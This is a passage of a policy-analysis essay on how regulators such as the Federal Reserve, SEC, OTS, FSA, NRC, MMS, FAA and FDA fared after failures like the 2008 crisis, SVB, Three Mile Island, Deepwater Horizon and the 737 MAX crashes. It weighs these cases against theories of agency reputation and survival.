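Politicians blamed several regulators for the 2008 financial crisis but then treated them very differently. In the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress gave more authority to the Federal Reserve and the SEC but abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. In Britain, Parliament broke up the Financial Services Authority.

### The Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the American central bank. It sets interest rates, lends to banks in emergencies and supervises many of them. It gained the power to ban unfair mortgage lending in 1994 but did not adopt broad rules until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. In a summary of reform plans, the Senate Banking Committee complained that the Fed had repeatedly failed to act on consumer protection despite demands from Congress. The Fed also angered many voters by lending $85 billion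 to AIG, a giant insurance company.

Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, conceded that its supervision should have been better. But he blamed AIG's collapse on a "huge gap in the regulatory system", which implied that some regulator, perhaps the Fed, needed more power.

In November 2009 Chris Dodd, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, proposed moving all bank supervision to a new agency, which would have left the Fed mainly with monetary policy (American Banker, *Dodd Unveils Tough Reg Reform Bill*). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, would also have lost its supervisory work. PBS's *Senate, House Financial Reform Bills Differ Over Fed's Role* (2009) reports that Dodd's draft would have eliminated the Treasury's two bank regulators as well.

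According to American Banker's *Dodd Goes for Broke with Tough Reform Bill*, Dodd had antagonized community banks, large banks, House Democrats and the Obama administration, among others. The administration wanted the Fed to supervise every large financial firm. The Fed's twelve regional Reserve Banks had close ties to local bankers, and both groups lobbied senators. A later version of the bill, which Perkins Coie's *The Dodd Bill* summarizes, kept the Fed as a bank supervisor but would have ended its supervision of smaller banks. In May 2010 the Senate voted 90 to 9 to let the Fed continue supervising them.

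Dodd-Frank allowed the Fed to supervise large non-bank firms, such as insurers, if a new council of regulators decided that their failure could endanger the financial system. The law also took some powers away from the Fed. The Fed can make emergency loans only through programmes open to many firms, and only with the Treasury secretary's approval, so it can no longer rescue a single company as it did AIG. The law also moved most of the Fed's consumer protection work to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

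The new power over non-bank firms was less important than it first looked. The council put four companies under the Fed's supervision, but a court released one, and by October 2018 the council had released the other three.

Carpenter, who was following the bill, argued in *Institutional Strangulation* (2010) that agencies' fights over turf and reputation were perhaps the most significant of the quiet forces weakening the reform, especially its protections for consumers. The Fed's campaign fits this argument well. But Congress still created the consumer bureau, so agencies defending their turf could not keep all their powers.

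### The SEC and Bernard Madoff

The SEC's most embarrassing failure was only loosely connected to the crisis. In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York investment manager, confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. The agency had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*.

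The SEC's inspector general found that examiners caught Madoff in lies and accepted implausible answers, according to Liberto's *SEC investigation* (2009). At one point they asked for his account number at the clearing house that records trades. A simple inquiry there would have shown that he was trading far less than he claimed. Madoff expected to be shut down the following Monday, but nobody followed up. SEC OIG's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no evidence of bribery or of interference by senior officials, and blamed "systematic breakdowns" in how the SEC worked.

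The SEC admitted nearly all of this. In *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure to Identify the Bernard L. Madoff Ponzi Scheme*, Khuzami and Walsh (2009), who headed the agency's enforcement and examination offices, told senators that nobody should excuse the SEC or deflect responsibility. They described new specialist units, better training and a 40% cut in enforcement managers, and they asked for more money. It was easier for them to be frank because Khuzami and the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, had both arrived in 2009, after Madoff's arrest.

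The SEC's survival was in doubt during the crisis, but Gibson Dunn's *The Dodd-Frank Act Reinforces and Expands SEC Enforcement Powers* (2010) describes how the agency emerged with wider jurisdiction over hedge funds, credit rating agencies and the governance of public companies. The SEC could also now fine almost anyone in its own proceedings, whereas before it had to go to court to fine people outside the industries it regulated.

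Little of this would have caught Madoff, because the SEC already had the powers it needed. The Dodd-Frank Act also let the SEC pay informants 10 to 30% of the penalties in large cases. That may have improved the tips it received, but several people had warned it about Madoff without being paid.

The SEC's effort to regulate hedge funds began before the crisis and is better evidence for the reputation account. In 2003 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, exposed illegal mutual fund trading involving hedge funds, and people asked why the SEC had missed it. The next year the SEC issued a rule requiring most hedge fund advisers to register. A federal court struck down the rule in 2006, but Congress granted the authority in 2010, much as it had for the FDA with tobacco. This fits Maor's model, with Spitzer as the rival regulator. However, the SEC had started studying hedge funds in 2002,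 so Spitzer's investigation cannot fully explain the rule.

The SEC's allies in 2010 included consumer groups and large pension funds, which wanted a stronger regulator. Its nearest rival was the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a much smaller agency. In 2008 the Treasury had suggested merging the two, but the congressional agriculture committees that oversaw the CFTC did not want to give it up.

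Congress expanded the SEC's authority more readily than its funding. ThinkAdvisor's *In Financial Reform Bill, SEC Facing Many Hurdles, Lawmaker Says* (2010) reports that Congress refused Schapiro's request to let the SEC fund itself, although the agency would need about 800 more staff for its new duties. A year later, in *Enhanced Oversight After the Financial Crisis*, Schapiro (2011) told senators that the SEC probably could not examine investment advisers often enough. The SEC also had to borrow staff from its other offices to run the whistleblower programme.

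### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was a Treasury bureau that regulated thrifts (savings institutions that mostly made home loans). It supervised IndyMac, a mortgage lender that failed in July 2008, and Washington Mutual, whose collapse that September is still the largest bank failure in American history. Because AIG owned a small thrift, the OTS was also responsible for supervising the whole group, including the unit that had sold the disastrous insurance on mortgage securities.

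The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded by fees from the firms it regulated, and Washington Mutual alone paid more than a tenth of them. A thrift that disliked its regulator could switch to another by changing its charter, and in 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the OTS. Critics concluded that regulators were competing to be lenient. The Treasury's inspector general then found that an OTS official had let IndyMac backdate an $18 million payment so that the bank would look healthier than it was.

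The OTS attributed Washington Mutual's failure to a run on deposits, in which customers withdrew $16.7 billion in ten days. Its acting director, Scott Polakoff, was more candid about AIG, telling senators in March 2009 that the agency should have acted sooner to make the company stop selling its risky contracts. His admission was unhelpful to the OTS because it showed that AIG had a regulator despite the "gap" Bernanke had described.

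Thrifts and their trade associations, potentially the agency's strongest allies, cared more about keeping the thrift charter, with its legal advantages for home lenders, than about who supervised it. Congress let them keep the charter. It transferred the agency's powers on July 21, 2011 and abolished the agency 90 days later, according to Justia's *Federal Reserve System September 9, 2011* (2011). Most of the work went to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury's other bank regulator. The FDIC took over supervision of thrifts with state charters, and the Fed, which Dodd had wanted to strip of supervision, took over the companies that owned thrifts.

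### The Financial Services Authority

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated banks, insurers and markets. In September 2007 customers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, in the country's first bank run since the nineteenth century. A parliamentary committee concluded that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. A year later the government had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland.

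The FSA published an internal audit in March 2008 that admitted serious failings in its supervision of Northern Rock. In 2009 its new chairman, Adair Turner, explained more broadly that regulators had assumed markets mostly correct themselves, and that politicians would have objected to stricter supervision before the crisis. His explanation was probably true, but it was not a reason to keep the FSA.

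The FSA lost its main political ally in May 2010, when the Labour government that had created it in 1997 left office. The Conservatives had already promised to abolish the agency. The Bank of England was an obvious replacement, and it wanted more authority. In 2009 its governor, Mervyn King, had complained that the Bank was like a church whose congregation came to weddings and funerals but ignored the sermons.

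Parliament passed the Financial Services Act in 2012, and the new system began in April 2013. A new arm of the Bank of England took over supervising banks and insurers. The Financial Services Authority remained the same legal entity but was renamed the Financial Conduct Authority. It kept roughly half of its old job, policing markets and the treatment of customers.

The Bank of England had supervised banks until 1998. Labour took the job away after two scandals, the closure of the fraudulent bank BCCI in 1991 and the collapse of Barings in 1995. The Bank had also been slow to help Northern Rock. Politicians therefore gave the work back to an agency with a flawed record, though its worst supervisory failures were older.

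### Why two survived

The table compares the agencies on the features that might have protected them.

| Agency | Size | Work that nobody else did | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Reserve | Central bank with twelve regional banks | Monetary policy and emergency lending | None yet; Dodd would have had to create one |
| SEC | More than 3,500 staff | Company disclosure and most securities enforcement | A much smaller regulator of futures |
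| OTS | About 1,000 staff | Very little, since thrifts had come to resemble banks | The OCC, in the same department |
| FSA | More than 3,000 staff | Nearly all British financial regulation | The Bank of England, which had done part of the job before |

Neither size nor the severity of their failures distinguishes the agencies that survived from those that didn't. The FSA was abolished even though it was nearly as large as the SEC, which survived. The OCC regulated Citibank, whose parent company needed $45 billion of public money, yet Congress gave the OCC most of the OTS's work.

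Of the five explanations for authority after failure that the Vioxx case suggested, the lack of a capable rival fits best. The timing is some evidence for this, because the Treasury proposed closing the OTS and giving its work to the OCC in March 2008, several months before IndyMac and Washington Mutual failed. The idea was already attractive because the two agencies did almost the same job, and the scandals gave Congress a reason to act on it.

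But expertise alone protects an agency's staff better than it protects the agency. According to Mondaq's *Financial Regulatory Reform Effects on Federal Thrift Institutions*, Congress moved everyone at the OTS, including its examiners, to the OCC. Many of the FSA's supervisors went to the Bank of England. A successor can acquire expertise this way, so it matters more whether politicians have a respectable institution to send the experts to. Dodd had to propose a new agency, and the Fed could argue that the new agency would work worse than the existing one. The Fed could also cite Northern Rock as an example of what happens when a central bank knows too little about the banks it may have to rescue.

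Missing powers are the next best explanation. The Fed could point to AIG as a gap in its powers, and the SEC could point to hedge funds and to the big investment banks, which it had supervised only under a voluntary programme. The OTS had been AIG's supervisor, and the FSA already had wide powers, so legislators had few missing powers to give either of them. However, the worst failures of the Fed and the SEC, on mortgages and Madoff respectively, involved powers that they had and did not use properly.

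The other explanations account for less of the difference in how the four agencies fared. Legislators needed to show voters that they were acting on all four. The Treasury wrote the first version of the American reform, so none of the three American agencies controlled the draft. Closing the Fed would have been enormously disruptive, but Dodd wanted to move only its supervision of banks, and Britain managed to reorganize a very large regulator over almost three years.

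Politics alone might also explain the different outcomes. A British government with a majority can usually pass its bills, while Dodd needed 60 votes in the Senate and faced opposition from his own party's president. If the Conservatives had needed as many allies, the FSA might have survived. Four agencies are too few to separate the effect of politics from that of having a replacement available, but the OTS case suggests that the replacement mattered, since the same Congress abolished the OTS and spared the Fed.

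### Silicon Valley Bank

The Fed failed visibly again in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed in the third-largest bank failure in American history. SVB served technology companies, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on selling some of them. The next day, depositors withdrew $40 billion. They were expected to ask for another $100 billion on March 10, the day California closed the bank, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website.

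Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review published within seven weeks of SVB's failure. It laid much of the blame on the bank's managers but also found that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency", as Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports. Supervisors had 31 open findings against SVB, about three times as many as at similar banks. Barr also blamed the Fed's 2019 loosening of its rules, after a 2018 law required it to fit them more closely to each bank's size and risk.

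Barr used the failure to argue for stricter rules, as Carpenter would expect of a regulator under attack. These included higher capital requirements, which make banks rely more on shareholders' money and less on debt. But Barr had begun reviewing the capital rules in 2022, before SVB failed, so the failure mainly gave him a better argument. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, and he had not completed it when he gave up the post in February 2025.

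### A second verdict on the same failure

President Trump then chose Michelle Bowman, who had voted for the looser rules in 2019. She had wanted an outside review of SVB since 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the Fed's first review as internal, quick and limited in scope. In 2026 the Fed hired the consulting firm Starling to write a new one.

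Bowman summarized the review's first findings in September 2026. She said that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, and that the 2018 law had not caused their delay. According to Liezel Once's *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (2026), the review blamed a culture in which examiners felt personally safer doing nothing than risking a mistake.

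This resembles Henry Miller's description of the FDA, but the effect on firms is the opposite, because a bank keeps operating as before if its examiner does nothing.

Bowman also argued that Randal Quarles, who had led the loosening of the rules, could not be responsible because he left in October 2021. This is weak evidence, since the rules he introduced stayed in force. Senators wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Starling appeared to have close ties to Quarles. They noted that several government reviews had identified the looser rules as a key contributor to the failure. Campbell (2026) wrote in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the first Starling report mostly reassessed three of those reviews.

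The second report, published on November 30, is more convincing. It found that supervisors had taken substantial action but had not solved the bank's problems, which fits Barr's count of 31 open findings better than the first summary did. It attributed this failure to the division of responsibility between the Fed's board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks, which had helped the Fed keep its supervisory role in 2010. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) adds that people who had held Bowman's job, or done its work, disagreed about how much authority it carried.

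Barr and Bowman thus drew opposite lessons from the same failure, and each lesson supported a policy its author already favored. Bowman has cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that in October 2026 she announced a plan to organize supervision into five regions and let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply. Congress had separately required regulators to let more small banks go 18 months between examinations, and in September the regulators doubled the size limit to $6 billion.

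Carpenter's account does not easily explain why the official in charge publicized the Fed's failures to justify a smaller role for it. She did not need a new statute to shrink that role, because Dodd-Frank left the size of the supervisory staff to the Fed's leaders.

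## Nuclear, offshore oil and aviation regulators after accidents

When Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, other regulators took over its powers, so savings institutions stayed regulated. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the government broke up the agency that regulated offshore drilling and also made the drilling rules stricter. The American nuclear and aviation regulators also failed badly before well-known accidents, but both survived and used their powers more strictly afterwards.

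### Three Mile Island

Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics doubted that one agency could do both jobs honestly, and in 1974 Congress split the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, while promotion went to a body that soon became part of the Energy Department.

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of the reactors. The instruments misled the operators into thinking the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but for several days nobody could say with confidence how dangerous the situation was.

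President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given safety its main attention. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still trying to nurture a growing industry, five years after Congress had tried to stop it from doing so.

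When a safety problem affected many plants, NRC staff labelled it "generic" and could then license a plant without solving it. They classed neither the valve that stuck open nor the second valve behind it as "safety-related", because each was treated as a backup for the other. Shortly before the accident, an inspector had inspected the reactor by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. The commission concluded that the NRC, with its existing organization, staff and attitudes, could not ensure "an acceptable level of safety".

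GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations of the accident, reports that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant, so the agency could not plausibly blame a lack of power.

The lack of a capable rival is again the best of the five explanations for why a failed agency can keep or gain authority. The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the NRC and its five commissioners with a new agency under a single head, but a new agency would have needed the same engineers. The Energy Department also had nuclear experts, but giving it the NRC's work would have reunited the two jobs Congress had just separated. Carter kept the NRC, replaced its chairman and gave the chairman's office more power.

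The NRC then demanded much more of the industry. It issued no operating licences for nearly a year. Its 1980 action plan required better instruments and control rooms, more training for operators, and an engineering adviser on each shift. Before the accident, its chairman had defended not imposing stricter emergency plans on existing plants, saying that cost had to be balanced against safety. Afterwards the NRC required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of every plant.

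Carpenter would expect this from a regulator whose performance had come under attack. But Carter, Congress and the Kemeny Commission were all demanding reform. As with the FDA's 1963 rules on drug trials, officials who only wanted to prevent harm would have done much the same.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the Interior Department that leased the seabed to oil companies, policed their safety and collected the government's share of their revenue. It already had a bad reputation. In 2008 the department's inspector general had reported that staff in the MMS's Denver office had accepted gifts from oil companies and had used drugs and had sex with those companies'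 employees.

Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, ordered the agency split up on May 19, while the well was still leaking. He said it had "three distinct and conflicting missions", according to the Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010). One new bureau took over leasing, another safety and environmental enforcement, and a separate office collected the revenue. The safety bureau, BSEE, gave October 1, 2011 as the completion date.

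Salazar could move quickly because the department had created MMS itself, in 1982. Congress was considering bills on the subject, which the Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* covers, but he did not have to wait for them. The NRC was much safer from abolition in 1979 because a statute had established it. An agency's legal basis can therefore affect whether it survives, whatever its reputation.

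Meanwhile the department suspended deepwater drilling for several months and tightened the rules. Companies had to run formal safety management systems, have outside experts check important equipment, and meet higher standards for blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well when it gets out of control.

In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum reunited the leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration, but kept revenue collection separate. In the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, he argued that reviews had traced the disaster mainly to companies' mistakes and not to the way MMS was organized. This is true of the blowout itself. But when the Interior Department finished dividing MMS in 2011, it said the spill had exposed the agency's "overly broad mandate and inherently conflicted missions". Burgum's order offers no new evidence about 2010.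 It stresses the cost of having two sets of managers and the administration's plans for more energy and mineral production.

Early industry reactions were mostly positive, according to Offshore's *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals*. The order ends the separation between leasing and safety after sixteen years, but it keeps the stricter drilling rules in force. Most of those rules had survived, although the department loosened some in 2019 and in 2023 restored part of what it had removed.

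### The 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down until the pilots lost control.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but it had delegated much of the work on the MAX to Boeing, where some employees check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Congress had encouraged this delegation, most recently in a law that President Trump signed about three weeks before the first crash. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in the plane's development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change.

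After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, FAA analysts estimated that the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed. The agency ordered a warning to pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. After a second MAX crashed, China, the European Union and many other governments grounded the plane before the FAA did. Foreign regulators had usually accepted the FAA's approvals with fairly light checks, but the European agency insisted on its own review before the MAX could return.

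The FAA had lost standing with an important audience, but its leaders did not ask to take back the work it had delegated. Daniel Elwell, the acting administrator, told senators in March 2019 that doing everything itself would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Niskanen would expect an official to treat that as a chance to grow, but Elwell gave it as a reason to keep delegating. Later that year, the agency did decide to inspect each new MAX itself before delivery, a job it had previously let Boeing do.

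Congress went further in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act required the FAA to approve the individual Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf, and let it fine managers who put improper pressure on them. The FAA could no longer delegate its review of new and critical design features until it had examined them itself. Manufacturers also had to disclose more about systems such as MCAS. The act made the FAA do more of its existing job but did not widen its remit, which had always included the design of airliners.

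On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Within three weeks the FAA used its existing powers to bar Boeing from building more than 38 of the planes a month. The FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, later admitted that the agency's oversight had been "too hands-off".

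The FAA acted more forcefully after a near-miss than it had after the first MAX crash, which killed 189 people. This fits the reputation account quite well, because by 2024 reporters and legislators were watching how the agency dealt with Boeing, and another lapse would have been hard to explain. But a conscientious official would also have trusted Boeing less by then. The cap of 38 planes a month also had little effect on Boeing at first, since the company built fewer than that for most of 2024. In autumn 2025 the FAA raised the cap to 42 and let Boeing resume some of the final inspections.

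### Losing the agency but keeping the authority

The government gained authority over offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon, but the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which had regulated it, was abolished. Whether regulation "grew" depends on whether one measures the authority of the government or of the agency.

Carpenter's theory is about the fortunes of agencies. It can explain why MMS, which was in disgrace and had hardly any defenders, was easy to break up. It does not explain why the drilling rules became stricter, which public anger and the inadequacy of the old rules explain better. The laws and rules that follow disasters are therefore the wrong evidence for the claim that agencies expand to protect their reputations.

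For the theory, whether MMS disappeared depends on whether outsiders saw the new bureaus as different agencies, because a reputation consists of what outsiders believe. Many MMS staff moved to the new bureaus and kept overseeing the same companies, with stricter rules to enforce. If the safety bureau was MMS under another name, a disgraced agency gained authority after all. But Salazar brought in Michael Bromwich, a former prosecutor, to lead the reorganization, and the new names and leaders were presumably meant to break the association with the Denver scandal. To the extent that this worked, the bureau was a new agency for the purposes of the theory.

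None of the three accidents gave a regulator authority over a previously unregulated activity. The NRC and the FAA used powers they already had or had delegated, and the bureaus that replaced MMS took over its work.

### The nuclear regulator loses ground

By 2024 politicians were accusing the NRC of being too cautious, the opposite of the fault the Kemeny Commission had found. Large majorities of both parties in Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the agency to license and regulate nuclear energy efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting its use or its benefits to society. The act also gave the NRC more freedom in hiring and pay, so Congress apparently wanted a faster regulator, not just a weaker one.

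President Trump went much further in his executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, May 2025). He accused the agency of trying "to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" whatever the cost, and pointed out that only two of the reactors it had authorized since 1978 had begun commercial operation. The NRC was not solely responsible for that low number, because power companies had begun cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed.

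Trump gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one could keep running, and limited its hourly fees to enforce the deadlines. He ordered staff cuts and a complete rewrite of its regulations by November 23, 2026. He also told it to cut its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to the legal minimum. The Kemeny Commission had called this committee the only independent body that regularly reviewed safety questions, and complained that it had too few staff.

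The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rewrite of its rules involves 27 rulemakings covering 47 regulations, plus 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from two senior Democrats, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). One proposal on reactor licensing ran to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The commissioners told a House subcommittee that they would meet the November deadline (American Nuclear Society, *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*). In September, however, their chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

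The rules the NRC had completed by mid-November 2026 mostly changed its procedures:

| Subject | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| Fees | Fixed caps on what the agency charges for its services |
| Earlier tests | Companies can reuse data from Energy Department and military demonstration reactors |
| Contested hearings | Hearings start before the technical review ends, and most should take about a year |
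| Advisory committee | Its reviews concentrate on new designs and important safety issues |

GAO (2026) describes the fee caps. Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, reports objections that the rule on reusing test data could bypass civilian oversight and that the military may accept different risks for its reactors. The NRC added a passage confirming that its safety standards still applied. It also left licensing standards unchanged in the hearings rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the advisory committee's chairman supporting the narrower reviews.

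A July 2026 proposal would change the substance of regulation more. Nuclear companies have to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limits. The NRC wants to replace this duty with fixed thresholds, and to let companies ask for higher limits on the public's exposure in some circumstances.

The NRC also had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. In Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026), Commissioner Bradley Crowell says 510 people left in 16 months while only 59 joined. The agency had made little use of the hiring and pay powers Congress gave it in 2024, spending $335,000 on bonuses for 18 people. Short-staffed reviewers now face fixed deadlines. Carpenter's findings on the FDA give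 some reason to worry about approvals granted just before a deadline, although Nieh says the NRC will take longer when safety requires it.

Trump also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in 2025. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that Energy Department officials joined the board steering the reforms. The department that promotes nuclear power therefore has a say in how the NRC regulates it, which partly undoes the split of 1974. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says Trump's orders have compromised the agency's independence. Nieh rejects this and says the NRC still makes its own decisions. It will be hard to judge who is right until the NRC rules on a reactor that the White House wants but NRC reviewers consider unsafe.

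The NRC still licenses every commercial reactor in the country, so its authority has hardly changed, but it has lost staff, some independence and perhaps some strictness. Its good safety record may have made these losses easier, because few voters remember Three Mile Island and caution looks less necessary after decades without a serious accident.

### Accidents that changed nothing

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators cut off the emergency cooling, much as operators would at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. The NRC published an account that listed the event as a valve malfunction and left out what the operators had done. One of its inspectors saw the danger and spent about five months trying to get his colleagues to act. He took his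 concerns to two of the commissioners a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

Hardly anyone outside the industry would have heard of Davis-Besse if that accident had not followed. Scholars and journalists rarely write about accidents that changed nothing, which distorts any conclusion drawn from the famous ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that regulators gain power after 20 of 100 serious accidents. If scholars write about 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 80, regulators will have gained power in three-quarters of the published cases but only one-fifth of all cases.

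No one seems to have systematically counted what happens to regulators after disasters. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues, compares how several countries responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, but it too starts from well-known disasters. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis found that 62% of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by the end of that period, and that changes in political control made termination more likely. He did not record which of them had visibly failed beforehand.

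Aviation would be a good place to start a proper count, because the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. A researcher could choose every accident above a certain level of harm, and a sample of near-misses, before looking at what followed. For each, the researcher would record any changes over the next five years to the rules on flying and, separately, to the FAA's powers, staff and budget.

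## The FDA's loss of independence, 2020–2026

If a good reputation sustains an agency's power, an agency that loses its good reputation should also lose power. The FDA is a good test of this because Carpenter thought its reputation had made it unusually powerful, and public trust in it has since fallen a long way. By the end of 2026, the agency had lost much of its ability to resist the White House but almost none of its legal authority.

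### A success that made things worse

Adam Kroetsch, the former FDA analyst who reviewed Carpenter's book for Asterisk, describes several controversies that followed Vioxx. Critics blamed the FDA for approving the opioid painkiller OxyContin and then for doing too little as the opioid crisis grew. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, overruled her staff to approve Exondys, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, despite limited evidence that it helped patients.

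Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA's handling of tests made it look obstructive. Its work on vaccines went much better. Officials told manufacturers early what evidence they would need, advised them during trials, and reviewed the results around the clock. The agency authorized the first vaccines in record time. Kroetsch calls this a triumph, but one of the sharpest declines in the FDA's reputation followed, as opinion on the vaccines divided along political lines.

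In Carpenter's account, each harm an agency averts gives the public another reason to trust it. The FDA gained trust this way by keeping thalidomide off the market, but not by authorizing the COVID-19 vaccines, even though the vaccines prevented far more deaths.

### Staff cuts and overruled reviewers

In 2025 President Trump appointed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary and Marty Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins University, as FDA commissioner. The FDA lost an estimated 15% of its employees to staff cuts. Its headcount had more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, so the agency was probably still much larger than when Congress passed the 2007 drug safety law.

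The loss of experience was more serious. *Marty Makary resigns as Trump's FDA chief* (Perrone and Kim, 2026) reports that nearly all of the agency's senior career officials left within a year, some under pressure. The drug center had six leaders in one year. One of them, the cancer specialist Richard Pazdur, clashed with Makary over drug reviews and announced his retirement three weeks into the job.

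Vinay Prasad, whom Makary had chosen to run the vaccine and biotechnology center, repeatedly overruled its staff to restrict who could get new COVID-19 vaccines. In November 2025 he wrote in an internal memo that the FDA had linked the vaccines to the deaths of 10 children, and he used this to justify overhauling how the agency approved vaccines. He published no evidence for the claim, and a dozen former FDA commissioners condemned the plan. In February 2026 he refused to consider Moderna's application for a new flu vaccine. Moderna prepared a formal challenge and asked the White House to step in, and the FDA reversed its decision.

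FDA leaders had overruled reviewers before, as Woodcock did with Exondys and Lester Crawford did with the morning-after pill. But leaders now overruled reviewers more often, and few senior career officials remained to object.

Makary's defenders thought the agency was working well. Axios' *The cloud over the FDA has not yet lifted* quotes a spokesman for Kennedy's department who said that approvals were at their peak and that the FDA relied on "first-class science" instead of lobbying campaigns. Senator Ron Johnson, a Republican, thought the agency's career researchers were biased towards refusing drugs, and complained that Makary had seemed proud of never overruling them. The claim that he never did so is hard to reconcile with what Perrone and Kim report about vaccines, unless Makary meant only his own decisions or only the rare-disease drugs that Johnson was investigating.

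Makary also offered faster reviews for drugs that supported "national interests". In a commentary in Newsday's *FDA turmoil* (2026), former medical reviewer Michael Blum argues that the administration tied some approvals to political considerations.

### The vapes of May 2026

Prasad left in April 2026. It was the second time in less than a year that he had lost the job after angering specialty drug companies and groups for patients with rare diseases.

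On May 5 the FDA authorized four vapes from Glas, a small company in Los Angeles. Two were menthol, and the other two, mango and blueberry, were the first fruit-flavoured vapes it had authorized. Around the same time it published guidance that lets companies sell some e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches before the agency has fully vetted them.

The guidance surprised the FDA's tobacco center. *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two staff members who said that some of the officials responsible for enforcing the vaping rules had learned of it only the night before. They then spent hours in meetings working out how to apply it. The agency had not asked for public comments before issuing the guidance. Mitch Zeller, who directed the center until 2022, wondered whether its experts had opposed the policy and been ordered to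 go ahead anyway.

The administration did give a public health argument for the new vapes. The FDA (2026) explained that a Glas device works only after the user proves their age with a government ID and pairs the device with a phone, and that the app randomly checks that the same person is still using it. In the company's research, most adults could complete these steps, while young people could not. FDA reviewers therefore concluded that Glas did not have to show that fruit flavours helped smokers more than tobacco flavour did. This reasoning fits the Tobacco Control Act's public health test, since a locked device should attract few new users.

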